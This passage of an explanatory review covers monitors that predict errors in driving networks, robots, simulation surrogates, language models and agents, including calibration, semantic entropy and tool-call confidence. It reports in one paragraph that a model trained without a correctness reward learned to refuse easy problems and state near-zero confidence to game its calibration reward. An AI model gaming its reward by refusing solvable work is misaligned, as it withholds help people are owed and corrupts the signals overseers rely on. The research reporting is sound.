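| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% | over 100 times an ensemble's |

Five networks caught almost as many failures as 50. They were also faster than MC dropout, because a desktop processor could run all five at once. The car travels about 3 centimeters in the 2.5 milliseconds they take, compared with more than 3 meters for ThirdEye, which takes at least a quarter of a second.

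The larger ensemble's main advantage was fewer false alarms. In severe weather, only the ensemble of 50 detected most failures without any false alarms, although Grewal and colleagues' summary says this of ensembles in general. More than half of the alarms from the ensemble of five were false in these conditions, compared with about a quarter of SelfOracle's, and SelfOracle caught 95% of the failures. SelfOracle did worst with the faulty driving networks, where it caught only 57% of failures, probably because the sunny images resembled its autoencoder's training images. The ensemble of five caught 92% of these failures.

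Even a very low false-alarm rate can be too high for a car. The ensembles' thresholds allowed false alarms in 0.1% of one-second windows of ordinary driving. An hour has 3,600 windows, so a driver could expect three or four false alarms an hour. That might be acceptable if the car only slows down briefly, but not if it pulls over each time.

Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator that found three seconds are enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour. When predicting failures three seconds ahead, both ensembles in the table missed about one in six. Stopping can also take longer in the conditions that cause the alarms. On a snowy road where a car can decelerate at only 2 meters per second squared, stopping from 30 miles per hour takes 6.7 seconds, more than twice the longest warning in the study.

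The monitors scored images from existing recordings, and no fallback acted on their alarms. The results therefore show that a warning was possible, but not that it would have kept the car on the road. They all come from one simulator, one network design and one task, which was keeping to a lane without traffic. Grewal and colleagues say that their findings may not hold for other simulators or driving systems.

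### What safety standards require

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines a fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system has to detect the fault and react within that interval. If a steering fault can take a car off the road in 3 seconds and the car needs 2.2 seconds to stop, the monitor has 0.8 seconds to raise the alarm.

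The standard is about faults in electrical and electronic systems, but a network that misreads a foggy image may be working as designed. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers this kind of hazard. Manufacturers following it look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behavior and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The parking monitor from Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, designed with both standards in mind, compares measurements of conditions such as fog, rain and light with the car's intended operating limits.

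Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO/PAS 8800, which was published in 2024 and adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, specifies what share of a network's wrong answers a monitor must catch. ISO 26262 has numerical targets for detecting random hardware faults, but these don't apply to a network's confident misreadings, which are not hardware faults.

The aviation industry standard ASTM F3269 describes an arrangement much like Simplex for functions too complex to verify fully in advance. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, some engineers hope to certify aircraft with such functions by thoroughly verifying the monitor, the switch and the backup. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for a check that inputs stay within the limits for which the system's performance is known. Like other checks for unusual inputs, this one misses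 errors on ordinary inputs.

### Robots without examples of failure

Many robot arms learn their movements by imitating people. The network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements, called the policy, learns from successful demonstrations, so its training data contain no failures to train an error predictor on. Collecting failures is slow, and there are many kinds. In the simple task of placing a square on a peg, one policy dropped the square early or late, put it on at an angle, or never picked it up.

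*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns only from successful runs. Its best score comes from a second network, trained to turn ordinary observations into random noise that follows a bell curve. The score is the sum of the squared outputs, since unfamiliar observations tend to produce values too large to be typical noise. An observation that becomes 0.5 and −1 scores 1.25, while one that becomes 3 and −4 scores 25. FAIL-Detect needs only one planned movement for each score, whereas the earlier method STAC compares many sampled movements.

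The threshold changes during the run. The monitor raises the alarm at time *t* if the score exceeds

$$\mu_t + h_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at that time and $h_t$ is a margin set by conformal prediction. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which uses the same kind of threshold, explains that scores naturally change as a task progresses. If a normal score is 1 while the arm is approaching an object and 5 while it is gripping it, a fixed threshold of 6 would miss a suspicious score of 4 during the approach. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a fixed threshold all the same, because some of its tasks vary so much in length that the same moment can belong to different stages of the work.

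The conformal guarantee covers whole runs. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, at most one successful run in 20 should trigger an alarm at any point during the run, provided the new runs resemble the calibration runs. A per-run rate is easier to interpret than a rate per one-second window, but the guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the monitor catches.

As with images, an unfamiliar input does not always lead to an error. Xu and colleagues tested a towel-folding robot with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula next to it, neither of which was in the training data. The robot usually failed but sometimes succeeded.

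### Robots that follow instructions

Distinguishing unfamiliar situations from failures matters more for vision-language-action models, which control a robot according to written instructions and are meant to handle new tasks. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed at 80% to 90% of the tasks they were trained on, but only 30% to 60% of new ones. A monitor that treats every new task as a failure would defeat their purpose.

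SAFE predicts errors from a model's internal features. Its developers found that one model's failing runs had similar features even when the tasks were different. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs of several tasks, with one success-or-failure label per run, and tested it on tasks it had not seen. The table gives the average AUROC for separating failed from successful runs in simulation.

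| Monitor | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability (two of the four test settings) | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| FAIL-Detect's best score | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Distance to nearest training features (cosine) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between successive plans | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The highest token probability, which corresponds to the softmax score, did little better than guessing. This may be because it measures the model's confidence in its next movement, which can be high even while the robot carries an empty gripper to the shelf. The performance of FAIL-Detect's score dropped the most on new tasks, as expected of a measure of unfamiliarity. SAFE had the best average, but with one of the models, comparing several sampled movements worked slightly better on new tasks.

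SAFE's threshold comes from successful runs of the training tasks, so its false-alarm guarantee does not strictly apply to new tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE to make failure detection more reliable when conditions change after training.

AUROC for whole runs also doesn't measure whether an alarm comes in time. If a robot drops a plate halfway through a run and the monitor raises the alarm near the end, the run still counts as a detected failure. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore scores each moment separately and compares the average alarm time with the average time failures began. The robot's planning also limits how soon a monitor can react. One model in that study plans 50 movements at a time and carries out five before it processes new observations, so a monitor that reads the model's features gets new evidence only every five movements.

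Sampling several plans for each decision can take too long. *VLA-FAIL* compares its method with three others that use 32 samples each, but tests those three on recordings because they were too slow to keep up with the robot.

Some fallbacks also require knowing what went wrong. A robot that has missed an object can try to grasp it again, but this won't help if it has picked up the wrong object. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trained a monitor to name the type of failure. On a real robot, one version was right 57% of the time for tasks it had seen in training and 16% for new ones, below the 20% expected from random guessing. For a new task, stopping or asking a person is therefore safer than choosing a repair based on the diagnosis.

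### A simulation that can check its own answers

When a neural network replaces a slow part of a simulation, the fallback is to run the original solver. This takes longer, but the answer is as accurate as it would have been without the network.

In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) tested a neural surrogate in a simulation of a collapsing star. At every time step, the simulation's solver calculates how neutrinos and matter exchange energy in each grid cell. The surrogate was a network trained on 2.7 million solver results. On held-out data, it reproduced 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98) in one of the main quantities, the number of electrons per nuclear particle. When Thümmler and Kuroda put the network into the simulation, the run crashed within two steps.

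The immediate cause was a different output, the energy of the matter. In 59% of steps this energy doesn't change at all, and in the rest it changes very little. The network's typical error was about 5,500 times the typical change, and later calculations amplified the error until the density in the simulation collapsed. Calculating the energy from other predicted quantities extended the run to 102 steps. More elaborate training extended it to a median of about 1,100 steps over five attempts, but the simulation needs 53,203 steps to reach the point where the star's core rebounds.

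Thümmler and Kuroda compared 14 networks of two kinds, trained on narrow or broad ranges of conditions. Within each kind, they found no significant relationship between a network's single-step error on held-out data and the number of steps it ran before failing.

They then added a monitor that measures the Mahalanobis distance of each cell's state from the training data and sends unusual cells to the solver. The simulation now ran for more than 1,000 steps without crashing, but it was slower than with the solver alone. To see why, let one solver call take one unit of time, a network call *r* and the monitor's check *g*. If the monitor sends a share *d* of the cells to the solver, the average time per cell is

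$$g + d + (1-d)\,r.$$

This is less than 1 only if

$$d < \frac{1-g-r}{1-r}.$$

With the measured values of *r* = 0.17 and *g* = 0.39, the monitor saves time only if it sends fewer than 53% of the cells to the solver. It sent 96.8%, so the calculation took 136% of its original time. The solver accounts for only a small part of the program's running time, so the whole simulation slowed down by 4% to 6%. For the same reason, even a perfect network that took no time would have made the simulation only about 1.2 times as fast.

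A faster monitor would not have changed the result. A simplified distance with *g* = 0.016 raises the limit to 98%, but in another test two networks of very different quality needed the solver for 98.1% and 99.7% of cells. Small network errors had moved the simulation into states far from the training data, so the monitor correctly rejected nearly all of them. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble detected these states better but still sent 94% of cells to the solver. Five networks of this size would take 85% as long as the solver, so they could save time only if fewer than 15% of cells needed the solver.

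The monitor also missed individually harmless errors. It detected large errors with an AUROC of 0.996, but small ones with only 0.66. In one run, the solver handled 99.88% of the cells and nothing crashed, yet after 6,000 steps the density at the center of the star was 20% too low. The error had grown by less than 0.004 percentage points per step, always in the same direction. To find such a drift, someone has to compare the whole run with a reference run, because a monitor that checks one prediction at a time may miss it.

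These measurements come from one program and mostly one star, and the formula gives better results for other computing times. In molecular simulations, a network predicts the forces on atoms in place of a quantum-mechanical calculation that can take minutes or hours. A common method is to train several networks and run the quantum-mechanical calculation whenever their predicted forces differ too much. The networks are so much faster that the method saves time even if most arrangements of atoms need that calculation.

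Researchers usually add the exact results to the training data, so that the networks agree more often in similar situations later. Thümmler and Kuroda also retrained their network on states it had reached during its own runs. Before the core rebounded, this extended the best run from 102 to 557 steps. After the rebound, it shortened the average run from 64 steps to 6.

### Which designs should the solver check?

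When the exact method is extremely slow, a team can check only a few cases. *Machine-learning surrogate models for nonlinear energetic-particle transport predictions in ITER* (Ghai, Spong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one exact simulation of a fusion plasma takes 250 to 300 node hours (hours on one node of a supercomputer), and that the networks that replace it need roughly a hundred thousand to a million times less computation. With a budget of 3,000 node hours, a team could check about ten cases, so it needs an uncertainty score good enough to identify the ones that most need checking.

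In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores work in car design. Their networks predict air pressure and friction on a car's surface. They compared MC dropout, an ensemble and a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process replaces the network's last layer and bases part of its uncertainty on how far an input's features are from those it learned in training. All the training cars were fastbacks, which have a sloping rear. The test also included notchbacks, which have a separate trunk, and estate cars.

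| | Gaussian process | MC dropout | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values inside the 95% interval, fastbacks | 90% | 51% | 68% |
| Same, after correcting the scale on other fastbacks | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Same correction, estate cars | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| AUROC, notchbacks against fastbacks | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| AUROC, estate cars against fastbacks | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Network runs per car | 1 | 20 | 5 |

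The Gaussian process had the most realistic intervals at first, mainly because it also learns the typical size of its errors. A simple correction removed this advantage on fastbacks, and the ensemble's intervals were the most realistic on estate cars. No method could distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks, but prediction errors were only slightly larger on notchbacks. The ensemble's pressure error was 35% higher on estate cars than on fastbacks, but its uncertainty was only 11% higher. Sending the cars with the most uncertain predictions to the solver reduced the average error among the rest, but Tangsali and colleagues call the improvement modest.

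To estimate the uncertainty of a car's total drag, an engineer needs to know the uncertainty at each point and how the errors at different points are correlated. If 100 points have independent errors of equal size, many of the errors cancel, and the typical error of their sum is ten times that of one point. If the errors all go in the same direction, the error of the sum is 100 times that of one point. For the ensemble, accounting for these correlations made the uncertainty of the drag 15 to 22 times as large.

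In a second test, on airflow around wing sections, both the Gaussian process and MC dropout underestimated their errors at angles outside the training range. After their error estimates were rescaled using angles within that range, the Gaussian process's errors outside it were typically 4.7 times as large as predicted, and MC dropout's were twice as large.

The third test used simulated car crashes in which engineers had varied the thickness of 33 parts. The models predicted how far selected points near the driver and passenger moved. After correction, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time with the Gaussian process and 98% with MC dropout. But two of the seven test designs behaved differently from the rest because the structure rebounded strongly. On these two, the Gaussian process's error was 3.5 times as large as on the other five, but its uncertainty was almost the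 same. MC dropout's error was 1.8 times as large, and its uncertainty was lower. Seven designs are a small sample, but an engineer who could run the solver only twice would probably not have picked these two designs from the uncertainty estimates.

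## Do these monitors work on language models and agents?

The error in a text answer can't be calculated by subtracting the prediction from the true value, as it can for a number such as air pressure. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer in different words, while changing a single letter can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A language model also has no fixed list of possible answers, so no single output gives the probability of "Paris" the way a classifier's output gives the probability of a class.

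A language model computes only a probability for each token, given the text before it. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that these probabilities mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to word it. Suppose a model would produce three wordings of the answer "Paris" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.5, and the entropy over the three is 1.49 bits, although the model names the same city every time. A monitor that treated 0.5 as a softmax score would reject the answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

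### Four signals

Token probabilities take no extra computation if the vendor provides them. A monitor can multiply them, average them or take the lowest.

Stated confidence, a number that the model gives along with its answer, is available even from models that return only text. But the model generates this number as text, and training can distort it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, who found that large models could judge their own answers fairly well, but that later training on human feedback could make them more overconfident.

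A monitor can also check whether several sampled answers to the same question agree, which requires only the model's text output. The answers should agree if the model has the information it needs, but may vary if it is making them up.

A probe on the model's internal activations adds almost no running time, but it needs access to those activations and usually a set of answers marked right or wrong.

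### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure agreement between meanings instead of wordings. They sample several answers and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model checks. Then they compute the entropy over the groups. If $p(C)$ is the share of answers in group *C*, the semantic entropy is

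$$H = -\sum_C p(C)\log_2 p(C).$$

One of their example questions asks for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The right answer is KRAS G12C, a mutated protein, but a model sometimes answered KRAS G12D instead. Suppose five samples give these answers:

| Sampled answer | Group |
|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 1 |
| It targets KRAS G12C. | 1 |
| The target is the G12C form of KRAS. | 1 |
| KRAS G12D | 2 |
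| Sotorasib acts on KRAS G12D. | 2 |

The groups have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for two groups. The entropy over exact wordings is 2.32 bits because all five answers are worded differently. If all five meant G12C, that entropy would still be 2.32 bits, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

It would also be zero if all five answers meant G12D. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

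The test covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. Asking the model whether its answer was true and scoring the answer by the probability of "True" gave 0.698. A probe reached 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different set. The test counted every kind of error, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy can't detect, so confabulations must have made up a good part of these models' errors.

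Grouping answers by meaning requires a judgment about which differences matter. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a language model when a television service had launched, some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put the two kinds of answer in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy, averaged over each claim's questions, identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

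### Agreement at a lower cost

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of meaning comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 calls, in addition to generating the answers. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations avoids this work at runtime, since it needs only one pass through the model (*SEReDeEP*, 2025). Its training targets come from sampled answers, so nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong. But like semantic entropy itself, the probe misses errors that the model makes consistently.

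*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) also reduces the sampling needed for training. The method samples two answers to each of several hundred questions and records only whether they agree. One comparison gives little information about a single question, so the method averages the comparisons over many questions with similar confidence scores. If a model's token probabilities give a confidence of 0.95 on 100 questions, and the second answer agrees with the first on 70 of them, the method replaces 0.95 with 0.70. At runtime, the model writes one answer and the monitor looks up the corrected score.

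Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough questions, the corrected score approaches the average rate of agreement. The gap between this rate and the model's accuracy depends on the model. If it repeats the same wrong answer on 15 of the 100 questions, at most 85 first answers can be right, however often the answers agree. In tests of nine reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) on five tasks, the correction substantially reduced the calibration error, measured against whether the answers were correct.

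### Stated confidence in frontier models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well 15 commercial models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, state their confidence. Each model answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was right. A quarter of the questions needed exact arithmetic, a quarter needed spatial reasoning, a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and the rest were practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

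The main measure was the Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated probabilities. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875.$$

Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367, and nearly all of its stated confidence values were either close to 25% or above 80%.

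The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which makes the model's score harder to compare with the volunteer's. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its real score was 28% lower. The volunteer was right on 70.5% and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. The volunteer's real score was about half that. By this calculation, the volunteer was better than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the comparison includes only one person.

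Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped only up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, where lower is better. On the unknowable questions, the better models stated about 25% confidence but were right much more often, so the options may have contained clues. Such underconfidence causes false alarms, which usually do less harm than accepting wrong answers.

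### Training for right answers

Companies often improve reasoning models by rewarding them for right answers to problems that a program can check. This reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Before Answering* that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters remained overconfident after this training. Before training, the largest model was right on 44% of mathematics problems, with a calibration error of 52%. Training raised its accuracy to 52%, but the calibration error was still 46%. If all of this error was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was above 95% both before and after training.

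Li and colleagues also trained two outside predictors on mathematics problems: a probe on the model's activations and a separate small language model that read only the question. The table gives the AUROC of each signal for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Signal | Mathematics | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, original model | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence, after training for right answers | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
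| Probe | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Separate language model | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Both predictors worked well on mathematics but lost most of their value elsewhere. On programming, the model solved 77% of the problems, and the probe's calibration error was 71%. If the probe always underestimated the model, it gave the model an average chance of about 6% of solving each problem. Li and colleagues think such predictors learn superficial signs of difficulty from their training questions. Predictors that also read the answer may transfer better. The judge trained on eight models' graded answers did so when it ranked answers to a new set of questions.

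Li and colleagues' own method trains the model to state its confidence before it answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and the target confidence is the fraction of attempts that are correct. If six of eight are correct, the target is 0.75, and a stated confidence of 0.95 incurs a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04. A separate reward for correct answers continues throughout training. Without it, the model learned to refuse easy problems and state a confidence near zero, which receives almost the full calibration reward.

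When a model states its confidence before answering, the estimate is available after about 10 tokens. On mathematics, a method that states it after the answer needed 840 tokens on average, and comparing several sampled answers needed about 9,500. A system can therefore send a hard question to a larger model before generating an answer. Confidence stated first had a lower AUROC on mathematics than confidence stated after the answer (0.73 compared with 0.85), but it was slightly better on the other two subjects.

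### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before a model starts to reason, it can only estimate how often it solves problems like the one it was given, but afterward it can judge the particular answer it reached. If it solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the ideal confidence is 60% before each attempt, then 100% after the six right answers and 0% after the four wrong ones.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train models to state both numbers. The target for the first is the share of attempts that are right, and the target for the second is whether this attempt was right. They compared this method with simplified versions of earlier ones, including the one from Li and colleagues, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The table gives results for a model with 30 billion parameters.

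| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.609 | 75.1% |
| Right answers only | 16.2% | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| Right answers and confidence before reasoning | 2.3% | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| Right answers and confidence after answering | 2.9% | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| CALIBER | 2.2% | 0.797 | 81.7% |

The model trained to state its confidence only before reasoning was almost perfectly calibrated but useless for monitoring, because it gave nearly the same confidence for every problem. A team that looked only at calibration error would have rated it as good as CALIBER.

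On these problems, CALIBER was hardly better than stating confidence once, after the answer. Its advantage was clearer on unfamiliar material such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where the calibration error was 2.5% with CALIBER and 13% when confidence was stated only after the answer. CALIBER still did poorly on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model was right only 5% of the time and had a calibration error of 40%, so its average confidence may have been around 45%. The reasoning also changed the stated confidence only slightly. For the smaller of the two models tested, with 7 billion parameters, confidence on unfamiliar questions rose by an average of 5 percentage points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

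### Guessing instead of declining

A language model can also act as its own monitor by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}},$$

which is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not answer correctly.

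The leading models differ widely on this measure. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The lowest rate in the firm's current results is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. The September figures are not strictly comparable with the current ones, because the October version of the test omits questions that had become too easy.

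The rate does not measure calibration, because it is calculated without any stated confidence. Someone who guesses at every question and correctly gives each guess a 30% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, yet has a rate of 100%. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in the current results, at 8%.

The rate also doesn't show how far to trust the answers a model does give. Consider two models and 100 questions:

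| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11% |
| Model B | 20 | 4 | 76 | 5% | 17% |

Model B guesses far less often on questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, but its answers are wrong more often because there are so many of those questions. The selective risk in the last column matters more to someone who acts on every answer.

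Much of the guessing probably comes from how tests are scored. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that benchmarks with no penalty for wrong answers reward models for attempting every question. The main score on its own test subtracts points for wrong answers and doesn't penalize declining to answer.

### Ten steps at 95%

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as searching, running code or sending messages, to complete a task. Each action can have its own confidence score. The product of these scores can be far from the chance that the whole task succeeds, even when every score is perfectly calibrated.

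Correct confidence estimates for each step of a task don't determine how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds in 95 of 100 runs, so a confidence of 95% is correct for every step. If the failures all happen in the same five runs, the task succeeds in the other 95. If no two failures happen in the same run, 50 runs fail and only 50 succeed. If the failures are independent, the task succeeds in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰).

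The exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities instead:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{t=1}^{10} P(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded}).$$

If all failures occur in the same runs, the first factor is 0.95 and the other nine are 1, so the product is 0.95. If no two failures occur in the same run, the factors are 95/100, 90/95, 85/90 and so on, and the product is 0.50. A step's calibrated confidence doesn't determine these factors, because calibration averages over runs that have already gone wrong and runs that haven't. The formula also assumes that an agent can't recover from a failed step, but an agent that repeats a failed search can still complete the task.

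In practice, an agent's errors tend to cluster in the same runs. Lin and colleagues tested an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a simulated household where tasks can take up to 50 steps. They used a planning program to measure the distance to the goal and counted a step as wrong if it increased that distance. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps, as if errors were independent, predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step in those 20 steps, but 62% had none. Over all 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

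Multiplying overconfident scores produces the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of four steps but succeeds at only 80% of them, the product is 81%, while the true chance of completing all four is 41% if the steps are independent. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions, the calibration error was 16% to 20% for single answers and 36% to 53% for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence at individual steps explained about ten times as much of the gap as the correlation did.

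### Stated confidence over 50 steps

An agent can also directly estimate its chance of completing the whole task. Lin and colleagues asked four models for this number at every step. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, in at most six steps. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did the household tasks. For comparison, the researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts success from the step number alone.

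The last two columns of the table give the average stated chance of success minus the real success rate, in percentage points. For the household tasks, "late" means the last ten of the 50 steps.

| Model and task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Gap, early steps | Gap, late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.591 | 0.562 | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | better than step number | 0.495 | +25 | +61 |
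| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 0.533 | 0.755 | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 0.293 | 0.768 | +30 | +83 |

Stated confidence did not consistently improve on the step number. It ranked runs better with Gemini, much worse on both household tests, and about equally well with Qwen2.5-32B, where the small difference could be chance. It was less well calibrated than the step number in all four tests, though the difference with Qwen2.5-32B could also be chance.

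The step number predicts the outcome of household tasks well because successful runs end early. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A run that is still going at step 40 will probably fail. The gaps imply that Llama's average stated chance of success rose from about 60% in the early steps to over 83% in the late ones, when few of the remaining runs would succeed. This would explain an AUROC below 0.5, which means that runs with higher confidence were more likely to fail.

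All four models were overconfident late in the run, and averaging over all steps can hide this. Suppose predictions made with 70% confidence are right 80% of the time in early steps and 50% of the time in late ones, with twice as many early steps. Overall, 70% are right, so the confidence looks perfectly calibrated. Something close to this happened with Qwen2.5-32B. Lin and colleagues recalibrated its stated confidence with one correction for all steps, which reduced the overall calibration error from 12.5% to 2.8% but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Teams should therefore check their agent's calibration separately for early and late steps.

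In household runs that contained a wrong step, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama. At that step, Qwen3.5-9B stated 86% confidence in its action and Llama 84%. Llama's figure was close to its average in early steps, so a confidence threshold would hardly have singled out the mistake. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because too few steps were left.

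These results come from two tasks, and the long runs used only small open models. Gemini, the one frontier model, took fewer than three steps on average, and its late gap is based on 13 observations. Larger models may estimate their progress better over long tasks, but these experiments give no direct evidence of it.

### Confidence in tool calls

An agent acts through tool calls, which are commands to other programs. A wrong call can be harmless or very damaging. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a tennis query that returns Venus Williams's titles instead of Serena's, and a request to remove one file that leads to a command to delete everything on the disk.

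MICE estimates how likely a language model's tool call is to be correct. It was tested on three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using calls to 50 tools. A simpler method, multiplying the token probabilities of a call, gave a confidence with a calibration error of 18% to 31%. MICE also reads out a provisional version of the call from every layer of the model and compares each version with the final one, because a call that emerged gradually over the later layers may be more trustworthy than one that changed completely in the last few. A small classifier, trained on 1,500 calls marked as right or wrong, turns these similarities and the token probabilities into a confidence.

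The best versions of MICE had a calibration error of about 3%. But replacing each raw confidence with the success rate of similar training examples was enough to lower the error to between 4% and 5%, so the information from the layers was not needed for calibration. That information did help decide which tool calls to run, and the benefit grew as wrong calls became more harmful. A version of MICE tested on tools left out of its training was also well calibrated, with errors of 3% to 5%.

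To decide whether to run a call, let a right call be worth 1, a wrong call cost *k*, and no call be worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the call is right, running it is better when $p - (1-p)k > 0$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If a wrong call does a ninth as much harm as a right call does good, the confidence threshold for making the call is 0.1. The threshold rises to 0.5 if the harm and the good are equal, and to 0.9 if the harm is nine times as large. An agent with a confidence of 0.8 should therefore run a search, where a mistake does little harm, but not delete a folder, where a mistake can do much more. This is Chow's rule with a different ratio of harm to good for each kind of action.

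### When should an agent stop or ask?

Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to interrupt an agent should depend on how much the interruption would improve the outcome, so a low chance of success is not enough reason by itself. Suppose two runs each have a 30% chance of success, a completed task is worth 1, and asking the user a question subtracts 0.1. In the first run, the request was ambiguous, and the answer would raise the chance to 80%, for a net gain of 0.4. In the second, a website is down, and the answer would raise the chance only to 35%, for a net loss of 0.05. The agent should ask in the first run and try another website in the second. The rule for calling a larger model in a cascade has the same form.

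The right response to uncertainty depends on its source. Lin and colleagues recommend asking the user when an instruction has several readings, looking up a source when the model lacks a fact, and repeating or cross-checking a query when a tool is unreliable. A single confidence score can't distinguish these cases. The group also found no standard way to estimate how much an interruption would help, and most evaluations measure only how well a score predicts failure.

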